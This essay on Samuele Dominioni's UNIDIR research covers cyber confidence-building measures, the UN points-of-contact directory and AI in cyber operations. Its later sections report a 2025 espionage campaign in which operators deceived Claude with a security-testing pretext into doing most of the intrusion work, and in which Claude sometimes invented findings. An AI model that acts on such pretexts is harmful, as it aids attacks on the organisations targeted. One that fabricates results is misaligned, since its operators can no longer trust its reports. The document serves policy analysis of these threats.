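# Samuele Dominioni on confidence-building measures, cybersecurity and military AI

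## Samuele Dominioni's work and what confidence-building measures are

Samuele Dominioni is a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN. UNIDIR's page *Samuele Dominioni* lists his fields as cyber diplomacy, cyber capacity-building (helping states acquire the skills and institutions to protect their networks) and confidence-building measures in cyberspace. A confidence-building measure, or CBM, is a step that states agree on to reduce misunderstanding, misperception and tension between them, such as sharing information or keeping a contact line open. Dominioni has published no known framework for military AI; UNIDIR's reports on CBMs in that field are by Ioana Puscas.

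### From elections to cybersecurity

Dominioni now studies voluntary commitments between governments, but his early research was on electoral fraud. In 2016 he completed a joint doctorate in political history and international relations at Sciences Po in Paris and IMT in Lucca. His dissertation examined how electoral fraud in Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia changes when Western governments press the regimes for cleaner elections. He found that the authorities improve the formal running of the vote while changing their methods of cheating, learning from what has worked or failed in other countries.

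During his doctorate he spent a semester at Columbia University in New York and did research in Tbilisi, then held a postdoctoral post in Bonn from 2017 to 2018, according to the Universität Bonn's page *Dr. Samuele Dominioni*. In April 2018 he moved to ISPI, an institute for international politics in Milan, where he worked at the Centre on Cybersecurity that ISPI runs with the defence company Leonardo. He has also consulted on projects for the Council of Europe and the European Commission.

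At ISPI he wrote two chapters on AI, both concerned with political regimes. In ISPI's *The Global Race for Technological Superiority* (2019), he argued that authoritarian states would probably not win the technological race. He drew on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who distinguish inclusive institutions, which spread power and let most people use their talents, from extractive ones, which keep power with a small elite. On this view, lasting innovation needs inclusive institutions. Dominioni argued that even China, the hard case for this view, still depended on foreign suppliers and state direction and would reach a limit without political reform. He mentions military uses only in passing, when he urges the United States and the European Union to keep investing in AI and quantum computing because both civil and military applications will depend on them.

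His second chapter, in Rugge's *AI in the Age of Cyber-Disorder* (2020), is about surveillance. He argued that authoritarian rulers can never be sure who threatens them or how well they have contained the threat, and that AI could reduce this uncertainty by sifting large amounts of data about citizens. He counted 78 countries with AI-enabled surveillance, including 31 autocracies and 20 liberal democracies.

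His work at UNIDIR dates back at least to the spring of 2022, when interviews began for his 2023 study, *Operationalizing a Directory of Points of Contact for Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*. He wrote it to help states design what became the UN's directory of national contact points for cyber incidents. In 2026 he and Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, edited a volume on the UN's cybersecurity talks of 2021–2025. According to its *Introduction* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), the team reviewed 3,210 interventions by states, 912 written statements and 198 working papers, together with session recordings and official reports. This material came to more than two million words, which the researchers coded partly by hand and partly with software, including ChatGPT.

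### What a confidence-building measure does

The UN usually speaks of information and communications technology (ICT) where others say "cyber". *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) defines CBMs in this field as sets of measures that states agree on to reduce "misunderstandings, misperceptions and other sources of tension among States". The definition concerns what governments believe about one another, not what they possess.

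Governments can easily form wrong beliefs about cyber incidents. Dominioni pointed out in 2023 that hostile activity crosses borders and takes place out of sight, and that victims struggle to establish who is behind it, so a government that misreads an incident may escalate quickly. Rugge adds that serious operations share many technical features with petty crime, that attackers plant false trails, and that an operation's purpose often becomes clear only after it has succeeded.

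Suppose that a power company's control systems fail in one country and investigators trace the intrusion to a server in the country next door. The neighbour's army may be responsible, or a criminal gang that rented the server, or a third state that wanted the neighbour to take the blame. UN experts warned in 2021 that the apparent origin of an operation may not be enough to attribute it to the state on whose territory it began. If the two governments have a contact line, the victim can ask questions, send technical data and request help before it decides how to respond. The reply may be a lie, but an offer of help or a refusal is still information, and without the line the victim would have to decide based on the server's location alone. A CBM cannot protect anyone from a deliberate attack that the victim has understood correctly.

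Unlike a CBM, an arms control treaty limits what states may have or do, and it often includes some means of checking that they comply. Rugge thought such a regime unlikely for cyberspace, because the main powers trust one another too little and nobody can verify compliance. A state can take part in a CBM and keep all its cyber weapons, which helps to explain why governments that are far from agreeing on a treaty will still accept CBMs. For the same reason, no number of CBMs amounts to disarmament.

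A norm sets out how states should behave. One norm, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reproduces in its yearbook for 2021, is that a state should not carry out or knowingly support ICT activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure in breach of its legal obligations. In 2015 a UN group of experts proposed a CBM on the same subject, under which states would voluntarily tell each other which categories of infrastructure they consider critical. The CBM supports the norm by letting other governments know what infrastructure a state regards as off limits, so that they do not target it by mistake.

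The UN treats norms and CBMs as separate parts of its "framework of responsible state behaviour", the body of understandings that member states have developed on ICT. Global Partners Digital (2019) counted four components: norms, CBMs, capacity-building and the application of international law. Dominioni and Persi Paoli count five because they include the shared understanding of threats. In practice, the distinction between norms and CBMs is not fixed. During the talks of 2021–2025, several states, including China and the Netherlands, wanted the responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities to become a global CBM. Dominioni reports that it did not, and the detailed guidance ended up under norms.

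### Cooperative and transparency measures

The experts the United Nations convened for its 2021 report on ICT sorted CBMs into two kinds. One kind is cooperative measures, which states carry out together. The standard example is the point of contact, a national office or person that other states can reach about an ICT incident. The experts advised states to appoint contacts at the policy, diplomatic and technical levels, define each contact's role in advance, and prepare message templates that can be used even when some information is missing.

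A state takes a transparency measure by showing something to others, and it can do this alone. For instance, it can disclose how it classifies ICT incidents by scale and seriousness. Other governments then have some idea of which incidents it would treat as minor or grave, and they can take this into account before one happens.

The experts' suggestions for transparency cover national strategies, the missions of security agencies, legislation, and lessons from past incidents, but not the tools that a state could use against others. A few governments proposed transparency about cyber capabilities in the later talks, but the idea found no further support. Dominioni attributes this to an aversion to "intrusive" CBMs, meaning those that states see as infringing their sovereignty or as no longer truly voluntary. That leaves mostly information that governments are willing to publish anyway. This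 makes agreement easier, but the measures reveal least about the matters on which rivals most distrust each other.

### From troop manoeuvres to computer networks

Some military CBMs of the Cold War were more demanding. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963 so that their leaders could reach each other in an emergency. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Advance notice helped the other side tell whether an army massing near a border was rehearsing or about to invade. Because the announcements concerned forces in the field, the other side could compare them with what it saw.

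According to *Confidence Building Measures and ICT*, a 2019 article in the *European Foreign Affairs Review*, the practice spread gradually during and after the Cold War and was extended to ICT once ICT had also become a source of friction between states. The UN had general guidelines for CBMs by 1988, and in 2021 its experts still recommended them to states for building confidence over ICT.

ICT security reached the General Assembly in 1998 through a Russian resolution. As Dominioni recounts in his chapter for Rugge's volume, Russia wanted a ban on "information weapons", including propaganda, and the United States objected that this could restrict free expression online. The compromise was a Group of Governmental Experts, a small body of specialists from selected states, which first met in 2004. The UN convened six such groups. Four reached consensus, and all four addressed CBMs.

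The fifth group broke up in 2017 without a report. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two bodies: a sixth expert group, backed by the United States, and an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), backed by Russia and open to all member states. Twelve states voted against the American-backed resolution, and Dominioni classed ten of them as authoritarian. In 2020 he concluded that global consensus on cyber norms had become "more difficult, if not impossible for the time being".

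Both bodies reached consensus within the next year, so his forecast of the outcome was wrong. But the division he described was real, since the sixth group's experts still called for further study of how and when the principles of humanitarian law apply to the use of ICTs. CBMs were easier to agree on. The table, which follows Dominioni's later account, shows how the proposals became more specific with each report.

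| Report | UN body | What it added on CBMs |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Second expert group | Support for CBMs in principle, including exchanges of national views on the use of ICTs in conflict |
| 2013 | Third expert group | Information on national points of contact; exchanges between computer emergency response teams, the specialists who handle incidents |
| 2015 | Fourth expert group | A directory of points of contact; voluntary sharing of national views on critical infrastructure |
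| March 2021 | First OEWG | Priority for voluntary information exchange, a shared understanding of terms, and scenario-based exercises |
| July 2021 | Sixth expert group | The division into cooperative and transparency measures; fuller advice on points of contact |

A second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025 and put the proposed directory into operation. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, succeeded it in 2026.

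Regional organisations were often ahead of the UN, whose expert groups drew on measures these bodies had already adopted. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki conference, has two sets of voluntary CBMs for ICT. The Organization of American States, the ASEAN Regional Forum and the Economic Community of West African States have developed their own measures. Rugge found the OSCE's commitments "admittedly very generic" but valued the channels of communication, which "might one day prove useful" in a crisis.

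It is hard to say whether CBMs have proved useful. The think tank interface notes that there is little research on how states put multilateral cyber CBMs into practice, and that comparisons across regions are especially scarce. The long, well-documented record of adoption is not evidence that any particular measure has prevented a conflict.

### ICT security and military AI at the UN

The UN deals with military AI in other forums. Military AI here means any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to decision support and weapons. For years the main forum was a different Group of Governmental Experts, on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2021, both ICT bodies agreed on their reports, but UNODA recorded that the weapons experts had no consensus on their chair's draft conclusions and could agree only to annex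 them. The General Assembly took up AI in the military domain as a separate subject in a December 2024 resolution.

Cybersecurity and military AI overlap more than the meetings about them do. Armies can use AI to break into networks, and intruders can hack the AI systems that armies use. A single team at UNIDIR, the Security and Technology Programme, covers cyber, AI, autonomous weapons and uncrewed systems, according to UNIDIR's page *Security and Technology*. Dominioni's research is on the ICT side. When he writes about AI at UNIDIR, he does so in the context of attacks on computer networks. One example is the ICT Intrusion Path, a model of the steps in a cyber intrusion that he developed with Persi Paoli.

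The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which advises the UN Secretary-General, now has a mandate that is not tied to either track. It is spending 2026 and 2027 on CBMs across international security and disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026).

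## The UN directory of national contact points for cyber incidents

The Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, or POC Directory, is the UN's list of national contacts for ICT incidents. Member states agreed in August 2022 to create it, and it opened on 9 May 2024. Dominioni published advice on its design in 2023, and in 2026 he analysed why states had accepted it but rejected many other proposals.

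### Lessons from ten existing directories

When Dominioni began his 2023 study, nobody had published research on how governments run such directories. He studied ten existing ones. Four belong to arms agreements: the Arms Trade Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the UN's Programme of Action on small arms. Three help investigators pursue cybercrime across borders. The other three deal with cybersecurity and belong to the OSCE, the Organization of American States, and ASEAN and Japan. Between March and June 2022, he held ten interviews with people who worked with these directories. To keep the interviews confidential, he published totals and did not say which directory did what.

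States had created eight of the ten directories through a formal decision. Naming a contact was voluntary in seven, and the contact details were not public in nine. All ten existed so that contacts could communicate, and in six the contacts could also ask each other for technical, legal or operational help. On average, two people in each secretariat looked after the list, usually alongside other duties.

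Interviewees complained most often about outdated contact details, which can go unnoticed because the directory doesn't show which numbers still work. They also described governments that lacked the money, skills or political will to set up a contact, contacts who stopped responding for long periods, and offices that lost their knowledge of the job when one official left.

Most of the study's remedies are simple office routines. The secretariat should send scheduled reminders, preferably to an address other than the one it is checking. It should confirm updates from unfamiliar senders with the country's foreign ministry. It should also run ping tests, sending every contact a test message and timing the reply. Dominioni advised states to name an office rather than a person, since people fall ill, go on holiday and change jobs.

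This advice rests on practitioners' experience. Dominioni did not compare directories that ran ping tests with those that did not, and he said he had not assessed whether any of the ten was effective. Secretariats often could not have told him whether their directory was effective, because they had no data on whether members used it. He recommended that they find out how often states use it and for what purposes.

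### What states wanted from a UN directory

For the second part of the study, Dominioni sent a survey to every member state's mission in New York. Between August 2022 and March 2023, 41 states answered. Of these, 39 considered a global directory important, and 21 of them called it essential. Thirty-one states supported having both diplomatic and technical contacts, and 24 opposed making nominations mandatory. Respondents wanted diplomatic contacts mainly to communicate and technical contacts mainly to give assistance.

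Respondents agreed almost unanimously that the directory was important, but this is not very informative because states had already agreed to create one in the month the survey opened. The answers on design are more useful, but they come from about a fifth of the UN's members. Only three African states replied. Russia replied, but the United States and China did not.

Most survey respondents did not want the secretariat to be responsible for capacity-building, but the OEWG's August 2023 report gave it such tasks. By the end of the talks, delegations described training and resources as essential for taking part in the directory.

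The directory that states built has much in common with Dominioni's recommendations. It lists diplomatic and technical contacts, nomination is voluntary, and UNODA maintains and tests it. These similarities do not show that his study shaped the directory, because the OEWG's chair had circulated a paper with many of the same features in February 2023, before the survey closed. Russia had proposed diplomatic and technical contacts two months before that, according to Oleg Shakirov's article *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* (PIR Center, 2023). Shakirov attended the talks for the PIR Center, a Russian think tank.

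### An invented incident

Suppose malicious software disables the computers that schedule cranes at state A's largest port. Investigators in state A trace the commands to servers in state B. Ministers in state A want to accuse state B publicly that evening, but officials persuade them to use the directory first.

State A's technical contact, its computer emergency response team, looks up its counterpart in State B and sends the addresses of the servers, the times of the connections and a sample of the software. It asks B to disconnect the servers and preserve their records. B's technical contact takes the request to the company that owns the servers, learns that a foreign customer rented them the week before, and sends the records to A.

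Meanwhile, A's diplomatic contact, an official in the foreign ministry, writes to B's foreign ministry to say that A is investigating, has not yet concluded who is responsible, and would like a reply by the next day. B's diplomatic contact must then obtain an answer that B's police, intelligence service and ministers can all accept. If both exchanges work, A can confirm that the servers are offline and compare the records with its own before it acts.

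The exchange can break down early if B's contact details are out of date or if B has listed an office that has no authority to handle incidents. UNODA's ping tests give contacts 24 hours to reply, so even a contact that passes every test might answer too late for ministers who want to react the same evening.

The exchange can also fail after the message arrives. A may be unwilling to send enough evidence, because doing so could reveal how it detects intruders. B may dispute the facts, or ignore the request on the grounds that the arrangement is voluntary. The PIR Center raised these possibilities before the directory existed and expected exchanges to go smoothly mainly between friendly states. In December 2022, Russia proposed a procedure under which a request would reach the technical contact only if the two governments had no tensions. In a tense case like this one, the experts who could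 establish the facts would have had to wait for the diplomats.

If B's own intelligence service attacked the port, the attacker learns from the message that A has found the servers. At a UN meeting in July 2026, the United Kingdom said that a state may decide against using the directory when an incident is clearly part of a deliberate state-sponsored campaign, according to the UN transcript. But A often cannot tell at the start whether an incident is part of one.

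### Launch and uptake

UNODA invited states to nominate their contacts on 8 January 2024. By the directory's launch in May, 92 states had done so, and the contacts held their first meeting on the day of the launch. The first ping test followed in June. In March 2025, UNODA, UNIDIR and the UN's International Telecommunication Union ran the first simulation exercise so that states could practise using the directory in an incident. UNODA also circulated an example message template that month, but states have not yet agreed on a standard one.

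More than 100 countries had joined the directory by February 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Global intergovernmental points of contact directory* (2025), which suggested that the others might lack awareness or capacity. Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) put the number at over 120 that October. The Global Mechanism now oversees the directory. Russia gave the latest figure, 125, on 23 July 2026 at the Mechanism's first substantive session, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. About two-thirds of UN members have therefore joined, but growth has slowed.

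The directory is the first of eight voluntary global CBMs that the OEWG adopted. Dominioni lists them in his 2026 chapter on the talks.

| CBM | What it asks of states | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nominate contacts to the POC Directory and use it | 2023 |
| 2 | Continue dialogue and consultations, from bilateral to multilateral | 2023 |
| 3 | Share national strategies, policies, laws and good practice | 2023 |
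| 4 | Encourage opportunities to develop and practise CBMs together | 2023 |
| 5 | Exchange information on partnerships that strengthen ICT security capacity | 2024 |
| 6 | Hold regular seminars, workshops and training on ICT security | 2024 |
| 7 | Exchange information on protecting critical infrastructure | 2024 |
| 8 | Strengthen cooperation with the private sector | 2024 |

Most of these measures ask states to talk, share documents or train together, which many already did. The directory is the only one that created a new tool, and it is the easiest to monitor. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, from interface, notes that progress is easier to follow when a CBM calls for a concrete output, such as naming a contact. It also warns against judging success by such outputs alone, because CBMs may build trust through the interaction and dialogue they bring about. That is reasonable,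 but it makes failure hard to detect, because the directory could still get credit for the meetings held to discuss it even if the listed contacts never responded.

### Use since the launch

States are using the directory for real requests, and some exchanges have gone badly. Germany told the July 2026 session that its cybersecurity agency, which is its technical contact, had confirmed receipt of a request from an unnamed state and recommended involving a second authority that could deal with the substance. Germany said the state kept sending the same request, and called this neither responsible nor sincere use of the directory.

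Russia complained of the opposite problem, saying that some governments ignored its requests for political reasons while accusing other states of cyberattacks without evidence. It also said some countries had listed bodies with no authority to cooperate, or could not keep a technical contact available at all times. Russia is an interested party, but its account of "dead contacts" matches what Dominioni's interviewees said about older directories four years earlier.

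No exchange through the directory is publicly known to have calmed a crisis. The successes that governments described in July 2026 mostly involved other channels. Tonga said that existing relationships with partners had brought rapid help after an attack on its health system. The Dominican Republic said that direct technical cooperation between states had been decisive during a ransomware attack on public services in its region. It said CBMs had made it easier to accept outside help, but described them as preventive tools that do not necessarily work for real-time response.

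This does not prove that the directory is useless, because a government that avoided a confrontation by sending a discreet message has little reason to announce it. The directory is also most valuable to states that have no other way to reach each other, and the European Union described it as a tool for that situation. Countries with close partners would probably call them first.

Small states value the directory but worry about the work it creates. Kiribati, which was still completing its nomination, said the small team that answers messages also defends its networks. The Pacific Islands Forum asked for a shared understanding that states would use the directory proportionately and with regard to the limited capacity of smaller administrations. The figures on use that Dominioni called for in 2023 would therefore need careful interpretation, because anyone who simply counted messages would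 take the repeated requests to Germany as a sign of success.

Better data on replies to ping tests would be a first step. The Dominican Republic wants the response figures to be shared, and Russia wants states to learn the results so that they can deal with contacts that do not respond. Argentina pointed out that tests alone will not make the directory succeed, since states must also be confident enough to use it when they need it.

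### Dominioni's explanation of the agreement

Dominioni's chapter on CBMs appeared in UNIDIR's *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (2026). He spoke when UNIDIR launched the volume at a side event of the Global Mechanism, according to the United Nations. The chapter covers the CBM discussions in all eleven sessions of the OEWG and examines why some proposals succeeded.

Dominioni first explains that the chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, and the member states chose early to concentrate on a measure they had a good chance of achieving. UN expert groups had been discussing national contacts since 2013, and two of the five questions Gafoor sent out before the first session were about them. Delegations could therefore move quickly from general statements to practical details.

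Dominioni then argues that the directory provided a way to advance other ideas. In the early sessions, a few states suggested ping tests and simulation exercises but found little support. More governments backed these ideas when they were later presented as ways to make the directory work instead of as separate CBMs. Similarly, some states explored a separate CBM on cooperation between computer emergency response teams, but the agreed texts mention such cooperation mainly in connection with the directory.

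He also thinks negotiators should leave room for proposals that are not yet ready. The directory took nine years to go from first mention to agreement, so an idea without support today may gain it later. The example is fair, but it doesn't show whether other proposals, such as the gender-focused CBMs that the OEWG discussed but did not adopt, will also gain support.

Dominioni says other proposals failed partly because delegations were averse to intrusive measures, such as mandatory message templates, an international council to attribute attacks, and transparency about cyber capabilities. They insisted that each state must control what information it shares and how it carries out a measure.

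The other reason is that states became cautious about adding to the list once they had agreed on its contents. France, South Africa and several others wanted to carry out the eight CBMs before adopting more, and some warned that a long list of unused measures would weaken the existing ones. Governments also cited a lack of time and resources. Dominioni considers it plausible that they also wanted to avoid politically divisive or technically demanding proposals. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands openly resisted a proposal on supply chains and market access that Iran and Russia supported.

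### How well the explanation holds up

The chapter is a careful record of what states said and which ideas reached the final texts. Its causal claims are less certain because they come from a single negotiation. Dominioni does not compare the OEWG with talks that began with a more difficult measure, and it is easy to call a measure feasible after states have agreed to it. Public statements are also limited evidence of motive, since a government that cites sovereignty to oppose transparency about its cyber capabilities may simply want to hide them.

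His best evidence is the history of the ping tests, a proposal that won little support on its own and more as part of the directory. Timing may explain some of the difference, because there were no contacts to test in the early sessions. By the time support grew, states had agreed on the directory's design and were preparing to open it.

Regional experience may also have mattered more than the order of the talks. The OSCE, the Organization of American States and ASEAN already had contact networks, so many governments knew what they were agreeing to. By Dominioni's count, states mentioned the OSCE 81 times in the CBM discussions, ASEAN 72 times and the Organization of American States 65 times. In *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) add other causes for the OEWG as a whole, including Gafoor's gradual approach, the quiet work of delegates who sought compromises,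 and support from UN bodies.

One of those bodies was UNIDIR, so Dominioni was writing partly as an insider. His institute helped to run the first simulation and organised events to encourage more states to join the directory, including one in February 2025 that the Russian government funded. Germany and the United Kingdom, which disagree with Russia about the directory, helped to fund the programme behind his 2023 study. These ties do not discredit his findings, but they are a reason to want independent research on whether the directory works.

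States also seem to have agreed on the directory without agreeing on what it is for. Russia presents it as an alternative to publicly blaming governments for cyberattacks. The United Kingdom says it doesn't affect any state's right to assign blame publicly, and Germany and the European Union regard it as a supplement to channels that already work. The OEWG was able to postpone this dispute by starting with a feasible measure, but the dispute has since resurfaced in the complaints about ignored and repeated messages.

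The Global Mechanism will be a harder test of Dominioni's explanation. Its two thematic groups deal with threats to critical infrastructure and with capacity-building, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Russia has asked for a separate agenda item or a special group on the directory. Sharing the results of ping tests would be a practical improvement to a measure that states have already accepted, and on Dominioni's account this should help the proposal succeed. Sharing them would also reveal which governments do not answer, which some may find intrusive. Dominioni identifies both pressures but does not establish which is stronger.

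## Artificial intelligence in cyber operations

Dominioni's most direct work on AI at UNIDIR is a short research brief, *Exploring the AI–ICT Security Nexus*, which Persi Paoli and Dominioni (2024) published in December 2024. It explains how AI was changing both attacks on computer networks and their defence. Part of the assessment was out of date within a year. Persi Paoli and Dominioni also suggested that states consider CBMs designed for AI, but did not propose any.

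### A guide for diplomats

The brief was for policymakers and diplomats in the UN talks on ICT security, including those without technical training. According to *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026), AI became a topic in those talks after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Some delegations feared that language models would make cybercrime and misinformation worse, while others worried about autonomous decisions and biased training data. China, Russia and a group of states represented by Nicaragua objected that the OEWG was straying into the work of other UN bodies.

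In July 2024, the OEWG's annual report noted that AI could create new vulnerabilities. Persi Paoli and Dominioni wanted to give states something more concrete, so they described what AI changed at each step of an intrusion. They simplified two established technical models, one from the defence company Lockheed Martin and one from the American research organisation MITRE, and drew on a closed UNIDIR workshop in October 2024. Their conclusions rest on published sources and expert opinion, not on a count of incidents.

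UNIDIR presented the results at a UN side event in New York on 5 December 2024. The announcement, *Unpacking the AI-cyber nexus in malicious ICT activities* (UNIDIR, 2024), lists Dominioni as a speaker alongside Persi Paoli, diplomats from El Salvador and South Korea, and a manager from Microsoft, which helped to fund the study. It does not include his remarks, but UN Web TV has a 72-minute recording. Dominioni also spoke at the launch of the OEWG volume on 21 July 2026 (UNIDIR, 2026), but neither the description of that event nor his UNIDIR profile mentions AI. The brief therefore remains the main evidence of his views on AI in cyber operations, though he did not write it alone.

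### The three layers of the ICT Intrusion Path

The ICT Intrusion Path, a model that UNIDIR also calls "Intrusion Phases", sorts the steps of an intrusion by whether they happen outside, on or inside a network's perimeter. The perimeter is the boundary between an organisation's own systems and the wider internet.

Attackers study a target and prepare their tools outside its perimeter, on public websites, social media and criminal forums. AI can help them sift large amounts of public information about an organisation. Defenders watch many of the same places for signs of trouble, and AI can summarise what they find. The brief cites a Microsoft team that used to need a week to process 50 articles and can now produce concise reports from them in minutes.

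An organisation's perimeter consists of firewalls, email filters and login checks. Attackers often get past these by deceiving someone who works there, and AI can make a fake message, voice or video more convincing. Defenders can use AI to improve their email filters, since older security software often recognises only malicious programs that experts have already identified.

The organisation's data and its employees' devices are inside the perimeter. An intruder who gets there looks for something valuable and tries to stay unnoticed. In 2024, Persi Paoli and Dominioni thought AI could help intruders with only a few techniques at this stage, such as deceiving the first victim's colleagues. They thought defenders had more to gain, because AI could pick out unusual activity and help staff decide which alerts to deal with first.

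### Where AI helped most in 2024

The brief's central claim is that AI helped attackers most outside a network's perimeter and defenders most on and inside it. The authors explained the difference largely by access to data. Defenders can train their systems on the large volumes of data their own networks produce, but attackers may know little about a network before they enter it. Generative AI was quickly increasing attackers' use of AI on the perimeter.

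The least developed use was malware that could direct itself, adapting to a network's defences in real time instead of following fixed rules. Persi Paoli and Dominioni gave two reasons for this: attackers might not have enough data about the target to train a model before the intrusion, and the malware would have to carry an entire AI model, making it so large that firewalls and detection systems would probably intercept it. They added that smaller models were becoming more capable and might overcome the size problem.

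Both reasons assume that attackers would train a model for a particular target and send it into the victim's network. Within a year, attackers had shown that they could instead use a general-purpose model that stayed on a remote computer.

### A largely automated campaign

In September 2025, the American AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its model Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group's operators chose the targets, approved the main steps and deceived Claude by claiming to be running legitimate security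 tests.

Much of this work took place inside the victims' networks, where Claude mapped internal systems and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic found that the model was most autonomous when it collected and analysed data. Persi Paoli and Dominioni had placed these tasks in the layer where AI helped attackers least, and had mentioned AI agents inside the perimeter only as a possible development.

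The obstacles they identified did not stop the campaign. Claude did not need training on each target's network because it could examine what it found and adapt. The attackers also did not have to get a large model past a firewall, since Claude ran on remote computers. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe another case, in which a Russian state-backed group used a data-stealing program against Ukrainian targets. The program sent queries to a language model hosted by the American company Hugging Face, so it did not have to contain the model.

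Neither case involved the self-contained malware that Persi Paoli and Dominioni had in mind, and their doubts about such malware may have been justified. But those doubts matter less if attackers can achieve much of the same effect with a remote model. Attackers who use someone else's model risk being noticed by the provider. Anthropic banned the group's accounts and notified the affected organisations. A group that runs an open model on its own computers would not face that risk.

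During the campaign, Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, so its report cannot show how common such campaigns are.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) gave access to companies that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic has since released more capable models and opened the programme to applications from other security teams.

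Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, judged the model a step up from earlier ones. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that it solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level security challenges and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. It had difficulty with a well-protected network whose defenders were responding to the attack.

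The model's practical effect is less clear. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June 2026 review, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but a less certain gain in finding them. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

Mythos Preview also shows a limit of the ICT Intrusion Path, which covers one network at a time. A flaw in a common operating system exposes many networks at once, and the software's maker usually has to fix it. Defenders' prospects therefore depend partly on who gets the best models first, as well as on defenders' data about their own networks.

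### What still holds

UNIDIR's February 2026 threat report, *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, Persi Paoli and colleagues, 2026), kept the three layers but listed many more uses of AI by attackers inside a network, including moving between systems, gaining wider access, avoiding detection and stealing data. It also describes malware that can modify itself in real time, which the 2024 brief had treated as largely a future possibility. The report's table shows what AI can do in each layer, but not how often attackers use it or where it helps them most.

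The layers are still useful for explaining an intrusion to someone without technical training. The brief was also right that AI helps attackers prepare. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite Google's finding that state-backed groups from China, Iran and North Korea used its Gemini model for research on targets and for deceptive messages, among other tasks. But the view that AI offers attackers little once they are inside no longer holds.

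The claim about defenders has better support. Mraz and colleagues say that AI-based defences reportedly helped to prevent large-scale disruption during the war in Ukraine. Mythos Preview also had trouble with an actively defended network, which fits the claim but does not show that AI made the difference. But the advantage is uneven, because strong AI defences need data, computing power and money that smaller organisations and some developing countries lack. Attackers can also manipulate the AI systems that defenders use, so relying too heavily on AI creates a new weakness.

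Persi Paoli and Dominioni called the brief a living document that should change as new trends emerged, and the 2026 table partly updates it.

### Four lines of work for states

The brief ends with four suggestions for states and others involved in the talks:

- **International law:** connect the separate discussions on AI and on ICT security, and identify any legal problems specific to AI.
- **Norms:** examine how AI could make existing norms harder to carry out, and how it could help states to carry them out.
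- **CBMs:** explore how existing measures, together with others that might be designed for AI, could support transparency and trust.
- **Capacity-building:** help states to protect themselves against AI-enabled threats and to use AI where they lack skilled staff.

The authors left a detailed assessment of how AI affects the UN framework to future UNIDIR research. It is unclear whether that assessment has appeared. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* (April 2026) refers to the 2024 model but says that governing AI in ICT security does not clearly fit the framework's five parts. It calls for further discussion, including in the Global Mechanism.

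This complicates the brief's suggestions, which correspond to four of those five parts, because states may need to do more than add AI to each existing discussion if AI does not fit the framework well. UNIDIR does not specify what is missing. In their 2026 conclusions on the OEWG, Dominioni and Persi Paoli say only that the rapid spread of language models was among the events that led states to discuss ICT security in a more grounded way.

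### The unnamed confidence-building measures

The suggestion on CBMs is one sentence long and does not specify which existing measures states should combine or what a measure designed for AI would involve. A note refers readers to Ioana Puscas's 2022 paper on CBMs for AI.

None of the eight global CBMs that states had already agreed on is specific to AI, but some could cover it. For example, governments that share their cyber strategies could include their policies on using AI in cyber operations. They could also use the POC Directory to ask about an AI-enabled attack, as they would about any other.

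In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. Contacts have 24 hours to answer a ping test, so an exchange through the directory might come too late to stop the intrusion.

Governments may also depend on companies to tell them that an attack is happening. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign and informed the authorities and the affected organisations. The existing CBM on the private sector encourages cooperation in general terms. A more specific measure could set out how governments pass such warnings to each other.

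Identifying who is responsible for an attack may also become harder. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that thousands of AI agents can act for one person or organisation without any clear outward sign, and that AI can produce false clues. They mention proposals to give agents digital identities and keep activity logs that others can check. Such records could help a government show that it had not ordered an attack, but sharing them could expose its cyber operations. In the OEWG, states rejected transparency about cyber capabilities, and they would probably object similarly to a CBM that required them to disclose these logs.

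## Confidence-building measures for military AI

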